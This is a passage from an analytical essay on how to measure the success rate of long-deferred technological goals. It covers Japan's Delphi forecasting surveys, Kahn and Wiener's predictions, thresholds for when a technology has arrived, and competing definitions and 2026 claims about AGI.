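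Another weakness of the charts as a sampling frame is that Gartner's analysts decide each year what to add and what to drop. The writer David Gerard notes that some entries vanish from later editions. Others are added late. The smartphone, for example, first appeared in 2006, already past the trough. Anyone who followed only the technologies that Gartner listed early would therefore miss some of the biggest successes and lose track of the failures.

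Mullany attributes belief in the hype cycle to survivor bias, arguing that successful technologies are easier to remember than failed ones because they are all around us. His charts support the claim that failures are common, but they contain no evidence about what people remember.

### Ten goals, four ways of counting

Suppose someone does find a complete record of ten goals, all set 40 years ago. People met four of them, after 5, 10, 20 and 30 years. They abandoned three, after 8, 15 and 25 years, and are still working on the other three. What was the success rate?

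The answer depends on how the coder counts the three abandoned goals. The table gives the share of goals met within 40 years and the chance that a goal still unmet after 20 years was met in the following 20. The second measure is closer to the question people ask about AGI.

| How the abandoned goals are coded | Met within 40 years | Unmet at 20 years, met by 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 40% | 14% (1 of 7) |
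| Exclusion | 57% | 25% (1 of 4) |
| Censored case | 51% | 25% (1 of 4) |
| Competing outcome | 40% | 20% (1 of 5) |

Coding abandoned goals as *failures* keeps them in the total permanently as unmet goals. On this count, four of the ten goals were met, or 40%. This rate is useful to someone who is about to set a new goal and wants to know how such goals turn out. It works less well for an old goal that people are still pursuing, such as AGI. Seven of the ten goals were unmet at 20 years, but people had already abandoned two of those, which makes those two poor comparisons for AGI.

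*Exclusion* removes the three abandoned goals from the record, which leaves four met out of seven. The resulting 57% is the success rate of goals that people never gave up. It is of little use for forecasting, because nobody knows in advance which goals those will be.

A coder who treats the three abandoned goals as *censored cases* counts each one until the year it was abandoned. Ten goals were being pursued when the first was met, eight when the second was met, six when the third was met, and four when the fourth was met. The estimated share still unmet after 40 years is therefore 9/10 × 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4, or 49%, which leaves 51% met. This is 11 percentage points more than the 40% actually met, which amounts to assuming that about one of the three abandoned goals would have been met if work had continued.

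*Modelling competing risks in nephrology research* says that a figure of this kind describes an ideal world in which the other outcomes do not exist, which here means that nobody gives up. That is a reasonable thing to want to know, but *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* (Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2004) explains that the method assumes the reason a case drops out has nothing to do with when its event would have happened. People usually abandon goals that are going badly, so 51% is probably too high even for the ideal world. The true figure there could be anywhere from 40%, if none of the three abandoned goals would have been met by now, to 70%, if all of them would.

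The fourth method treats abandonment as a *competing outcome*, an event that prevents the one being studied. After 40 years, 40% of the goals were met, 30% were abandoned and 30% are open. The share met is the same as under failure coding only because all ten goals are the same age. If the record included goals set last year, dividing the number met by the total would count those as unmet before they had had a chance, whereas the competing-outcome method allows for their age. It is also the most useful method for old goals. Of the five goals people were still pursuing after 20 years, they met one in the next 20, abandoned one and kept pursuing three.

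The choice can matter a great deal in real data. Alligon and colleagues cite a study of stem-cell transplant patients, who might relapse or die first. The estimated risk of relapse within five years was 51.5% when the analysts treated deaths as censored cases and 31.6% when they treated death as a competing outcome.

Unlike patients who die, abandoned goals can come back. Bell Labs stopped funding speech recognition research soon after Pierce's letter and resumed a few years later. A coder who closed the case in 1970 would have counted speech recognition as dead, though it is now standard on phones. So the rules need to specify how long work must have stopped before a goal counts as abandoned, and to allow cases to be reopened.

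### Overtaken by something else, or out of money

Goals are abandoned for different reasons. According to Schaeffler's *Ingenious misses*, an article in a company magazine, Bauer's five reasons for failure include technical problems, superior competition and misjudging the users. Japan's official forecasting surveys also recorded why goals were not realised. A good record would include the reason alongside the outcome, because the reason affects how the case should be coded.

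When a goal is abandoned because of superior competition, the coder has to decide whether the goal was the device or the job it was meant to do. The videophone was superseded, but the goal of seeing the person at the other end of the line was met. If a substitute had met one of the three abandoned goals in the example, the success rate would be 50% when coded by the job and 40% when coded by the device. Under either coding, it makes no sense to treat such a goal as censored. Once the substitute exists, hardly anyone has a reason to finish the original, so its chances are much worse than those of goals still being pursued.

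AGI is defined by what it can do, so it should be coded by the job to be done rather than the method used. If researchers dropped today's language models and reached AGI by another method, they would have met the goal. A forecast about language models in particular would need to be coded by method.

Goals that lose their funding are harder to count. Congress, for example, did not fund the 1969 plan to land people on Mars. It is reasonable to treat such a goal as censored from the year it lost its funding if the money stopped for an outside reason, such as a war or a recession, since the loss is then arguably no evidence about whether the goal was technically possible. But funders also cut programmes because the results disappoint them, and then the loss of funding is partly a sign of slow progress. Since the two motives are usually mixed, it is safer to record the loss of funding as a competing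 outcome, and to use the censored figure only to estimate what steady funding might have achieved.

Whether a goal counts as abandoned also depends on whose projects the list covers. Germany gave up its fast breeder reactor at Kalkar before it produced any power, but a Soviet one, the BN-600, began supplying electricity in 1980 and is still running in Russia. The fast breeder would therefore count as abandoned on a list of German projects but as achieved on a list of the world's. Likewise, AGI would not count as abandoned if one company gave up while others continued.

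Lack of demand is different again, because the engineers may have done what they set out to do. Edgerton describes the Oxtrike, an improved cycle-rickshaw that an Oxford engineer designed for small workshops in poor countries to build. It worked but never spread very far. Concorde carried passengers faster than sound for 27 years, although Edgerton told strategy+business that it was an economic failure and a dreadful waste of money. A study of whether engineers reach their technical targets should count both as successes, and they should count as failures only if the goal was to sell the product.

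These distinctions also explain why the high failure rates often quoted for innovation are of little help here. CNRS News quotes the semiotician Bernard Darras as saying that industry expects seven to nine in ten innovations to fail, and Bauer says in *Ingenious misses* that at least 85% of the development time invested in products ends in nothing. Bauer counts a product as successful if it earned back its development costs. By that standard, Concorde and many other products that worked were failures.

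### Which way memory leans

So far, forgotten failures are better documented than forgotten successes. Golder and Tellis showed that leaving out dead companies had changed a research finding, and according to the counts from Gartner's charts, a large share of once-promising technologies fell out of favour and did not return. There is a plausible explanation for why people forget successes, and there are good examples, but no study described here asked people to name technical goals and then compared their answers with a complete record.

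A list of deferred technologies understates success regardless of what people remember, because it contains only open goals. In the ten-goal example, the success rate on the list would be zero. A critic who adds the four met goals but forgets the abandoned ones gets four out of seven, or 57%, compared with 40% for the full record.

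## What became of goals that were written down in advance?

The entries in an advance list are fixed before anyone knows the outcomes, so goals that are later met stay on the list and nobody has to recall the failures. The longest series of such lists comes from Japan, where since 1971 the government has asked experts what science and technology will achieve over the following 30 years, and has later checked the results.

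### Japan's surveys

The surveys use the *Delphi method*, which Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer of RAND, a US research institute, introduced in 1964 with a study of more than 100 experts, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Has Futurism Failed?*. The organisers put the same questions to a large group of experts at least twice. In the second round, each expert sees a summary of the first answers and may revise their own. Some experts move towards the majority, so the answers converge.

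In the Japanese surveys, experts answer questions about short statements called topics. One topic from 1971 was a worldwide network for booking transport and hotel rooms, which the experts expected by 1980. Another, from 1992, was a vaccine against HIV, which they expected by 2003. The predicted year is the median of the answers. Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, counts 644 topics in the first survey, then 656, 800, 1,071, and 1,149 in the fifth, published in 1992, for a total of 4,320. Each survey drew between 1,316 and 2,482 replies.

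The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), which now runs the surveys, had twelve expert panels judge these topics while preparing its ninth survey in 2010. The panels marked each topic as fully realised, partly realised or not realised, and gave a reason for every failure. They judged about 70% to be at least partly realised.

The panels did not compare the predicted year with the actual one, because it is often hard to say exactly when something came true. Their 70% therefore counts every goal met by about 2010, whether early, on time or decades late, and does not measure how often goals slipped.

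### Twenty years after each survey

By 2010, topics from the 1971 survey had had almost 40 years to come true, while those from the 1992 survey had had only 18. Comparing the surveys at the same age is fairer. The Institute for Future Technology's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* reports how panels assessed each survey roughly 20 years later.

| Survey | Year of verdict | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
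|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

Weighting each survey by its number of topics gives 18% fully realised, 53% partly realised and 29% not realised. The success rate is therefore 71% if partial realisation counts as success and 18% if it does not.

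The share of fully realised topics fell from 28% to 10%. Slower progress or more optimistic experts might explain the fall, but the topics also changed. In 1971 the experts expected 24% of the topics to come true within ten years. By 1992 that share was below 2%, so the later list contained hardly any easy topics. It also had more topics about the widespread use of a technology, which depends on social conditions as well as engineering. The institute notes that these are hard to judge and often end up as "partly realised". The change in topics cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the 1977 list had a larger share of short-term topics (32%) than the 1971 list, yet a smaller share of its topics came true in full.

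One pattern in these figures favours the sceptic about AGI, which is itself an old unmet goal. About 20 years after the surveys, 71% of topics had been realised at least in part. In 2010, when the topics from the 1970s were more than 30 years old, the figure for all five surveys was still about 70%. Yokoo reports that more topics became fully realised over time, but that the unrealised 30% did not shrink. So a topic that had got nowhere after 20 years seems to have had little chance of being realised in the next ten or twenty.

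The evidence for this pattern is rough. New panels reassessed the old topics, and if they downgraded some earlier successes, this would have hidden topics that were achieved late. According to Yokoo, some of the 30% had also become pointless, so nobody was still trying to achieve them, whereas researchers are still working hard on AGI.

NISTEP later commissioned a second check, covering the surveys of the 1990s. According to the Institute for Future Technology's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2022), researchers first looked for evidence such as press releases and news reports. They sent questionnaires to NISTEP's network of experts about topics they could not settle this way, and specialists then reviewed the verdicts. Again, about 70% of the 1,596 topics had come true in full or in part. In August 2023, NISTEP published Kuroki and Yokoo's *Evaluation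 of long-term perspectives on S&T*, which evaluates topics from its past surveys.

This second 70% comes from a slightly harder set of topics, because the set includes 147 that the panels had marked as unrealised in the 1992 survey and none that they had marked as realised. The institute's summary omits the number of those 147 that had since come true, which would directly test whether old unmet goals stay unmet.

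### Fields and reasons

Success varied by field. Topics in medicine, life science, the environment and safety did well if partial success counts. Information and communications had a high share of full successes. Transport and energy did badly. NISTEP's *Contribution of Science and Technology to Future Society* (2010) links the poor results to the heavy planning these fields require, and argues that bigger plans need more frequent revision.

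Fusion, which is on the usual list of deferred technologies, comes from energy, one of the two fields with the poorest records. A sceptic who draws examples from energy will find more failures than one who draws them from medicine or computing. Computing's better record doesn't necessarily extend to AGI, because many of the computing topics were for services such as online booking, which needed much less new science than AGI does.

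Technical problems were the most common reason for failure. In medicine and health they accounted for more than 75% of the unrealised topics. In energy, transport, construction, space and marine technology, cost was also a major obstacle, and sometimes the main one. The early surveys contained more social topics, for which the panels more often blamed social problems or a lack of demand.

In communications, by contrast, the panels said that about 30% of the unrealised topics from 1987 and 1992 had been overtaken by another technology, according to the Japanese original of Yokoo's article. One of these was a worldwide ISDN network (an early kind of digital telephone line), expected by 2004. If topics were coded by the job instead of the device, this one would count as met, because the internet now does what ISDN was meant to do.

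Other verdicts look odd today. The panels listed electronic newspapers sent by satellite or television signal under "low needs". The experts of 1987 had expected these to be widely used by 2001. People do read newspapers electronically, but over the internet. The panels also listed programming a computer by voice, expected by 1996, under "low needs". People can now describe a program aloud to an AI model and have it write the code.

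### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

The best-known American list written in advance is in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. It gives 100 technical innovations that they thought "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century".

Albright asked eight experts from industry and universities to judge the list (*What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, 2002). Each expert independently marked every innovation from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?", as in "What were they thinking?"). A 2 meant a good prediction that had come true, and a 3 meant "not yet". An innovation counted as a success if its average mark was 2 or lower, and about 45 of the 100 passed.

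The results by field resemble the Japanese ones. Albright found that about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct, while no other field did better than 50%. Albright's explanation is that technologies are easier to forecast when they improve steadily for decades while their costs fall, as computer chips did.

The four innovations with the best marks were cheap high-capacity communication, business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to homes and lasers with many uses. The four with the worst were human hibernation for months or years, hibernation for hours or days, nuclear explosives for jobs such as mining, and cheap ground-based missile defence. In 2000, a sceptic could have compiled a list of deferred technologies from the same five pages of the book that gave an enthusiast a list of triumphs.

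Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, doubts that anyone can say whether 45% is a good result. Nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely they thought these innovations were, so there is no baseline for comparison. Some entries are also too vague to judge. The panel agreed fairly well about satellite broadcasts to home receivers, but much less about "new techniques for keeping physically fit". The judges also differed greatly in how many innovations they thought had happened.

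Muehlhauser's stronger criticism is that Kahn and Wiener were far too confident. They wrote that for each innovation one could find a responsible opinion that it was very likely to arrive by 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of these estimates. This could mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the innovations to arrive, or only that they thought each of those had a good chance.

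To decide between these readings, Muehlhauser turns to the book's second list, of 25 "less likely" possibilities. Kahn and Wiener described these as even bets, give or take a factor of five, which implies chances between about 17% and 83%. If everything on the main list was more likely than that, each innovation on it must have had a chance above 83%, yet only 45% arrived. This argument takes a loose remark about betting odds literally, but 45% is also well below the 65 to 90% that Muehlhauser assigns to a "great likelihood" on the milder reading.

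Slightly fewer than half of the innovations described as "very likely by 2000" had arrived by then. This is a reason to discount confident dates for AGI, but not to expect that it will never arrive, since dozens of the innovations did arrive.

Other people have scored the book more harshly. A lay reader who went through 135 of its predictions counted 27 hits and 22 partial hits, a success rate of 20%, or 36% if partial hits count. A consulting firm checked 32 of the book's forecasts against their dates and passed 12, or 38%. These counts cover different parts of the book, so they don't measure the same thing, but anyone who quotes a success rate for Kahn and Wiener still needs to say who did the counting.

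### Forecasts checked against their dates

The firm, Bryce Space and Technology, did the work for Open Philanthropy. Unlike the Japanese panels, its analysts tried to find out when each event had happened. They took forecasts of ten years or more from 16 documents on technology, energy, population, the economy and other subjects (Mullins 2018, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*). They found 761 specific enough to check and could verify 435 of them.

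The analysts passed a forecast if the event happened early or late by no more than 30% of the forecast's length. For example, a 1990 forecast of an event in 2000 passed if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. Of the 435 forecasts, 152 passed, or 35%. For technology, 47 of 128 passed, or 37%.

The results varied widely between documents. NASA's *Outlook for Space*, which extrapolated numerical trends, had 19 successes in 28 forecasts. Gordon and Helmer's 1964 RAND study, which introduced the Delphi method, had only 11 in 61, partly because of its wording. For example, it forecast that soldiers would have a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984, but the bazooka had been in use since 1942, so the analysts assumed that they must be misreading the forecast.

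These figures support the claim that predicted dates for technology are usually wrong. They give less support to the claim that technologies usually arrive late, because a forecast also failed if the event came too early. Mullins concludes that long-term forecasts are equally likely to err in either direction, but this conclusion is seriously flawed because the analysts could measure an error only if the event had happened. After they removed twelve forecasts whose dates were more than 23 years out, 423 were left, and only 236 of these had a measurable error. Many of the others were for events that had not happened by the time of the study. Any of those events that eventually happen will be late, but the average excludes them.

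The expert forecasts, nearly all of them from the RAND study, show how misleading this can be. Nineteen of the 58 in the trimmed sample had come true, on average six years earlier than predicted. Someone who looked only at those 19 would think the experts had been too cautious, but the other 39, two thirds of the total, had not come true. The sceptic's list has the opposite bias, because it includes only technologies that have not arrived.

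The data do not show that expert opinion beat an uninformed guess, although Mullins reports that every forecasting method did. The firm estimated that a guess would succeed 21% of the time. Experts succeeded 17% of the time, and the statistical test established only that they were not significantly *worse* than guessing. Forecasts based on numerical trends succeeded 49% of the time. AGI dates that rest on expert opinion alone therefore come from a method with a poor record in this study, although nearly all the evidence on that method comes from one document written in 1964.

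Longer forecasts passed about as often as shorter ones (34% at ten years and 36% at more than twenty). But the allowed error grows with the length of the forecast, so similar pass rates don't show similar accuracy. A ten-year forecast can be three years out and still pass, while a 30-year forecast can be nine years out. An earlier project by the same firm, on 300 technology forecasts, found that those longer than ten years were less accurate than shorter ones.

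### What the authors of a list still decide

Someone still has to choose the goals on an advance list. For the ninth Japanese survey, the organisers asked the panels to pick mainly topics that seemed achievable by 2040, according to NISTEP's *The 9th Delphi Survey* (2010). A rule like this excludes most long shots. The earlier surveys also seem to have had few of them, since the experts expected only about 2.5% of all topics in the first five surveys to take close to 30 years. The success rate for these lists therefore mainly covers goals that experts already thought were within reach.

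Many of the topics were also modest, and some were hardly technical. In 1987, the experts expected that by 2000 about 1% of the cost of Japanese public buildings would go towards improving their appearance and fitting them to their surroundings, but this did not happen. A topic from 1992 was the founding of an organisation to train earth scientists, which also did not happen on time. Modest goals can fail for social reasons, so removing them from the record would not necessarily lower the success rate.

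A less obvious problem is that repeated topics make the pooled success rate too low. Once people had met a goal, later panels had less reason to list it again, while an unmet goal could return in survey after survey. This is a mild form of length bias. Preventing cancer from spreading through the body, for example, appeared in four of the five surveys, with a later date each time. In three of them the organisers listed it under both medicine and life science, so it accounts for seven of the 4,320 entries. Some goals that people met also appeared more than once, such as a national emergency medical network in 1971 and 1977, so the size of the effect is unclear.

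Generous judges would make the rate too high. The twelve panels had 4,320 topics to judge, an average of 360 each. Each panel was scheduled to do this at one meeting in January 2010, where it also had to discuss the first results of the new survey. The members may have prepared their verdicts beforehand, but they can't have debated each one for long. They were also working for the organisation that runs the surveys, and Yokoo, who works there, cites the 70% as evidence that the surveys are fairly reliable.

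At least one verdict is hard to defend. In 1992 the experts expected that by 2016 human efforts, including better use of natural energy and less waste heat, would help bring the Earth's heat budget into balance. In 2009 the panel declared this partly realised, more than five years early, although greenhouse gases were still building up in the atmosphere and the planet was still gaining heat.

The firm Mullins worked for was stricter about evidence and usually required two independent sources. As a result, it left out 43% of the forecasts it had set out to check, mostly because it ran out of time or the information was too poor. Nobody knows whether those forecasts were more or less accurate than the rest.

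### The most ambitious topics

AGI is much more ambitious than a hotel booking network, so the overall rate may be a poor guide to it. The rate for ambitious goals alone would be more useful, but it is hard to tell which goals were ambitious, because achieved goals tend to look easy afterwards. Satellite television in the home, for example, sounds like a modest prediction now, but it did not exist in 1967.

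The experts' own predicted dates are a better measure, because they were set before the outcome was known. Yokoo reports that topics with earlier predicted dates were generally more likely to come true. This is partly because more time passed between those dates and the panels' judgment, but it also suggests that harder goals did worse.

Life science was an exception. In 1992 the experts expected 46 of its topics, nearly half the field, to come true after 2010. By the end of 2009 the panels judged that 29 of them, or 63%, had come true at least in part. Energy and space also had many distant topics, but only one or two in each field came true early.

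Expert surveys can badly miss a breakthrough, as they did with cloning. In 1971 the experts predicted that scientists would clone laboratory animals from ordinary body cells by 2000. In the 1997 survey they put the cloning of livestock from such cells at 2015. Just after they answered, scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned in this way. Yokoo blames the method, because a median hides the views of a well-informed minority. The example is a warning to both sides of the argument about AGI, since a forecast date can move further away shortly before the goal is met.

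The panels listed thirteen topics from 1992 that had come true more than five years early, all of them only in part. One, which the organisers had filed under life science, was AI that mimics the brain's thought process. The experts had expected it by 2017, but the panel judged it partly realised in 2009, three years before neural networks began to transform image recognition. Someone who accepted that verdict could cite the entry as a goal that arrived early, or as a failure if they required full realisation.

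Several of the most ambitious topics had clearly failed by 2009, including an HIV vaccine, a treatment to stop cancers from spreading, and the extensive industrial use of room-temperature superconductors. The experts of 1992 had rated all three among the 100 most important topics, and the panels blamed technical difficulty for each failure. Together with Kahn and Wiener's hibernating humans, these failures suggest that the rate for ambitious goals is well below 70%. But these examples, too, were picked after the outcomes were known, so they can't be used to calculate the rate.

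The newer surveys may eventually supply a measure of ambition that nobody could adjust in hindsight. Since at least the ninth survey, the experts have been able to answer that a topic will never be realised, or that they do not know, and the share who gave those answers could serve as the measure. An assessor in 2040 could use it to sort the ninth survey's 832 topics and see how the least promising ones turned out. NISTEP's *第12回科学技術予測調査* (2024) announced the twelfth survey, which has about 836 topics and looks ahead to 2055.

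## When has a technology arrived?

The Japanese panels needed some idea of what would count as success before they could call a topic "partly realised", and Kahn and Wiener's judges needed one before they could give a topic a 2. That standard is the *arrival threshold*. Two coders who both have the facts right but set different thresholds can reach opposite results, with one reporting that fusion, quantum computing and the artificial heart have all arrived and the other reporting that none has.

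### A ladder with five rungs

Most of what people mean by arrival falls on one of five rungs:

1. *Laboratory demonstration*: someone has shown the central effect, however briefly.
2. *Working prototype*: a complete machine has done the job at least once.
3. *First sale or clinical use*: a customer has bought the machine or its output, or doctors use it outside a trial.
4. *Competitive cost*: buyers choose it over the alternatives on price.
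5. *Widespread use*: it has become an ordinary part of life or industry.

The coder also has to say what the job is, because each of the three goals has an easier version and a harder one.

The easier version of the fusion goal is a controlled reaction that releases more energy than it receives. In December 2022 the lasers of the US National Ignition Facility delivered 2.05 megajoules to a capsule of fuel, which released 3.15 megajoules. A shot in April 2025 released 8.6 megajoules. The harder version is supplying power to a grid, and the facility is far from doing that. Its lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid for the 2022 shot, and it has no equipment for turning the heat into electricity. No fusion plant supplies a grid. Microsoft agreed in 2023 to buy electricity from a plant that the company Helion planned to open in 2028, but a coder should not record a first sale until the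 product has been delivered.

For quantum computing, the easier version is beating ordinary computers at a task the builders choose. Google announced in 2019 that its chip had solved a sampling problem in 200 seconds that would take a supercomputer 10,000 years. IBM replied that a supercomputer could do it in two and a half days, and by 2024 other researchers had solved the problem on ordinary processors faster than the chip had. Newer quantum chips have since outperformed ordinary computers again. The harder version is breaking RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption, by finding the factors of a 617-digit number. IBM researchers used Shor's method to factor 15 in 2001. In 2025 Craig Gidney of Google estimated that breaking RSA-2048 in less than a week would require just under a million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, which is far more than any existing machine has.

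Quantum computing also reached its milestones out of order. D-Wave sold a quantum computer to Lockheed Martin in 2011, eight years before Google's demonstration, but that type of computer cannot run Shor's method.

An artificial heart that keeps a patient alive until a transplant is easier to make than one that replaces the heart permanently. The surgeon Denton Cooley first used the temporary kind in 1969, and US regulators approved a device for that use in 2004. In December 1982, surgeons in Utah implanted a heart meant to be permanent in the dentist Barney Clark, who lived for 112 days connected by hoses to a compressor. In 2006, US regulators gave limited approval for permanent use to the model that Robert Tools had received in 2001, but surgeons implanted very few and the maker dropped it.

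The table counts how many of the three goals have reached each rung.

| Rung | Easier versions: energy gain, a chosen task, bridge to a transplant | Harder versions: grid power, RSA-2048, permanent heart |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory demonstration | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Working prototype | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 (heart) |
| First sale or clinical use | 2 of 3 (quantum computing, heart) | 0 of 3 today |
| Competitive cost | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
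| Widespread use | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Some of these entries are debatable. The right-hand column credits fusion with a laboratory demonstration because a power station would depend on energy gain in the fuel, though a strict coder could require electricity generation. The heart's cost is hard to judge because some patients who receive one have no alternative. These doubts don't change the overall result. An enthusiast who codes the easier versions at the second rung finds that all three technologies have arrived, while a sceptic who codes the harder versions at the third finds that none have. Adding a crewed Mars landing, the other usual entry, changes these counts to three out of four and none out of four, since no version of it has been achieved.

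### Thresholds that move

Either coder can defend their choice of threshold as long as they don't change it after they know the outcome.

The Japanese surveys show how easily the standard for arrival can rise. In 1971, as Yokoo recounts, the experts expected materials that convert more than 20% of sunlight into electricity by 1984, and this came true. The 1977 survey kept the 20% but added a price of at most a thousandth of the then-current level. The 1982 topic was cells made of amorphous silicon, a thin-film material, with an efficiency above 8%. This also came true, but by 1987 the topic was large amorphous cells above 20%, which the panels judged unrealised in 2009. The ninth survey no longer specified the material and forecast general use in 2027.

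The organisers did nothing wrong, since a survey of the future has little use for goals already met. But someone who coded "better solar cells" as a single goal would see its date slip from 1984 to 2027 and miss the two successes along the way. They would also miss that ordinary crystalline panels are now cheap and convert more than 20% of sunlight, so they meet the need even though the amorphous version failed.

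Lowering the threshold is just as easy. The panels' "partly realised" category was broad, covering topics only some of whose contents had come true and topics that had come true "from some viewpoints, but not from all". One 1992 topic was practical gene therapy for many genetic diseases, which the experts expected by 2016. The panel marked it partly realised in 2009, three years before European regulators approved their first gene therapy.

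A subtler mistake is to judge AGI by one rung and its comparators by another. For example, someone might say that fusion has not arrived because no home runs on it, but that AGI has arrived because a model scored 99% on a test. This holds fusion to the third rung or higher and AGI to the first. Sceptics can make the reverse mistake by accepting that computer chess arrived with one match in 1997 while requiring AGI to transform the economy before it counts as having arrived.

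### When coders disagree

Even with a fixed threshold, two people can read the same record differently. Yokoo lists a goal for controlling city traffic, which appeared in all five surveys, among the unrealised topics, yet marks the 1982 version as partly realised. That version required wide use in cities of more than half a million people. The 1971 version has no such mark, although it sounds easier, since it required a system only in metropolitan areas of more than a million. The organisers divided the topics among the panels, so there is no second set of verdicts for comparison.

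The usual remedy is to have two people code every case separately and then measure how far they agree. The raw percentage is misleading, because two coders who guessed would also agree some of the time. *Cohen's kappa*, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two coders judge 20 goals. They agree that two have arrived and 14 have not, and each coder marks a different two of the other four as arrived. They agree on 80% of the goals. Each coder marked 20% as arrived and 80% as not arrived, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8, or 68%. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. If each coder had marked half of the goals as arrived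 and they still agreed on 80%, kappa would be 0.6.

If two coders mark every goal on a list of deferred technologies as unmet, they agree completely, but the agreement expected by chance is also 100%, so the formula for chance-corrected agreement becomes zero divided by zero. Their agreement is therefore no evidence that they share a threshold for when a technology has arrived. To test that, they would also have to code some goals that people have met.

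Weighted kappa suits a ladder better than unweighted kappa, because it gives less weight to a disagreement between neighbouring rungs than to one between the first and the fifth. No version of kappa can show that the coders are right, since two coders who both mistake a press release for a working prototype will still agree with each other.

### Which definition of AGI?

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era". When they asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026). A few days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test.

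OpenAI and Microsoft once had a strong financial reason to define precisely when AGI had arrived. Under their October 2025 agreement, a panel of independent experts had to confirm any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI, and that confirmation would have ended the share of revenue that OpenAI pays to Microsoft. According to Huxiu's *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026), the companies replaced this test with fixed dates in April 2026, so the payments run until 2030 and Microsoft's licence until 2032, whether or not OpenAI reaches AGI.

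Other people's thresholds remain, and they give different answers.

| Standard | What it requires | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks | The broad competence of an individual person | Met, in their judgment |
| "Weakly general" AI on Metaculus | One system that passes four set tests | Three tests reportedly passed by February |
| "General" AI on Metaculus | Harder tests, one of which needs a robot | No public demonstration |
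| OpenAI's charter | Better than humans at most economically valuable work | Not shown |
| The broad definition | Virtually any cognitive task, as well as a human | Not met |

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs the two questions in the middle rows. Both were still open in a listing from mid-2026, when the median forecast was September 2027 for the weaker question and November 2030 for the stronger. The weaker one requires a conversation test, a set of sentence puzzles, a school-leaving exam and a classic Atari game. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), the business professor Ethan Mollick posted in February 2026 that only the game remained. But he cited a different model for each of the other three tests, and the question requires one system to pass all four. A newer model could very probably pass those three together, but someone still has to run the tests.

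AGI Society warns against the same kind of pooling with Astra. A stronger internal model at OpenAI produced the proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and Astra formalised and verified it. An assessment of Astra alone should therefore not credit it with finding the proof.

The stronger Metaculus question shows that a threshold can be too strict in one way and too lenient in another. It requires a robot that can assemble a model car, which is more than AGI needs if AGI means doing *cognitive* tasks, so the question could stay open for years after most people agreed that AGI had arrived. But its rules also accept a credible statement by the developers that their system could pass, so it could close without a robot assembling the car.

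OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", a standard close to the fourth rung. OpenAI reported no result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of professional work, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026). Even a high score wouldn't settle what counts as valuable work. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation specialist at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that this depends on wages, laws and what societies choose to reward (*OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026).

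The best evidence against the broad definition comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. In November 2026 its researchers reported that models' abilities in AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). The models did much worse on tasks that depend on judgment. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its researchers found none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to a summary in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) of MIT Technology Review's coverage. These two weaknesses refute "virtually any" only if they are typical of judgment-heavy work, but designing a useful test is a fairly ordinary task for a researcher.

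### The case that AGI is already here

The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, argued in a Comment in Nature in early 2026 that AGI had already arrived. According to Johnson's account for the university, they begin with what general intelligence does not require. A machine need not be perfect or able to do every cognitive task, since no person is. It also need not work like a brain or be *superintelligent*, meaning far more capable than people.

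They then set out three tiers of evidence, each more demanding than the last. The first is roughly the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human in a written conversation. Judges in another San Diego study took the model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual people. The second tier is expert performance, such as winning gold medals in academic olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few humans achieve. They concluded that the best language models had reached the first two tiers, and that if individual humans have general intelligence, so do these models.

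The case has since grown stronger. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, widely regarded as the most important open problem in mathematics. AI has now reached the third tier too, at least in mathematics.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford date the arrival even earlier. They argued in 2023 that the language models of the time were already AGI, because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas told Musser, for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that generality and skill are separate. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but can do nothing else, and the first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate.

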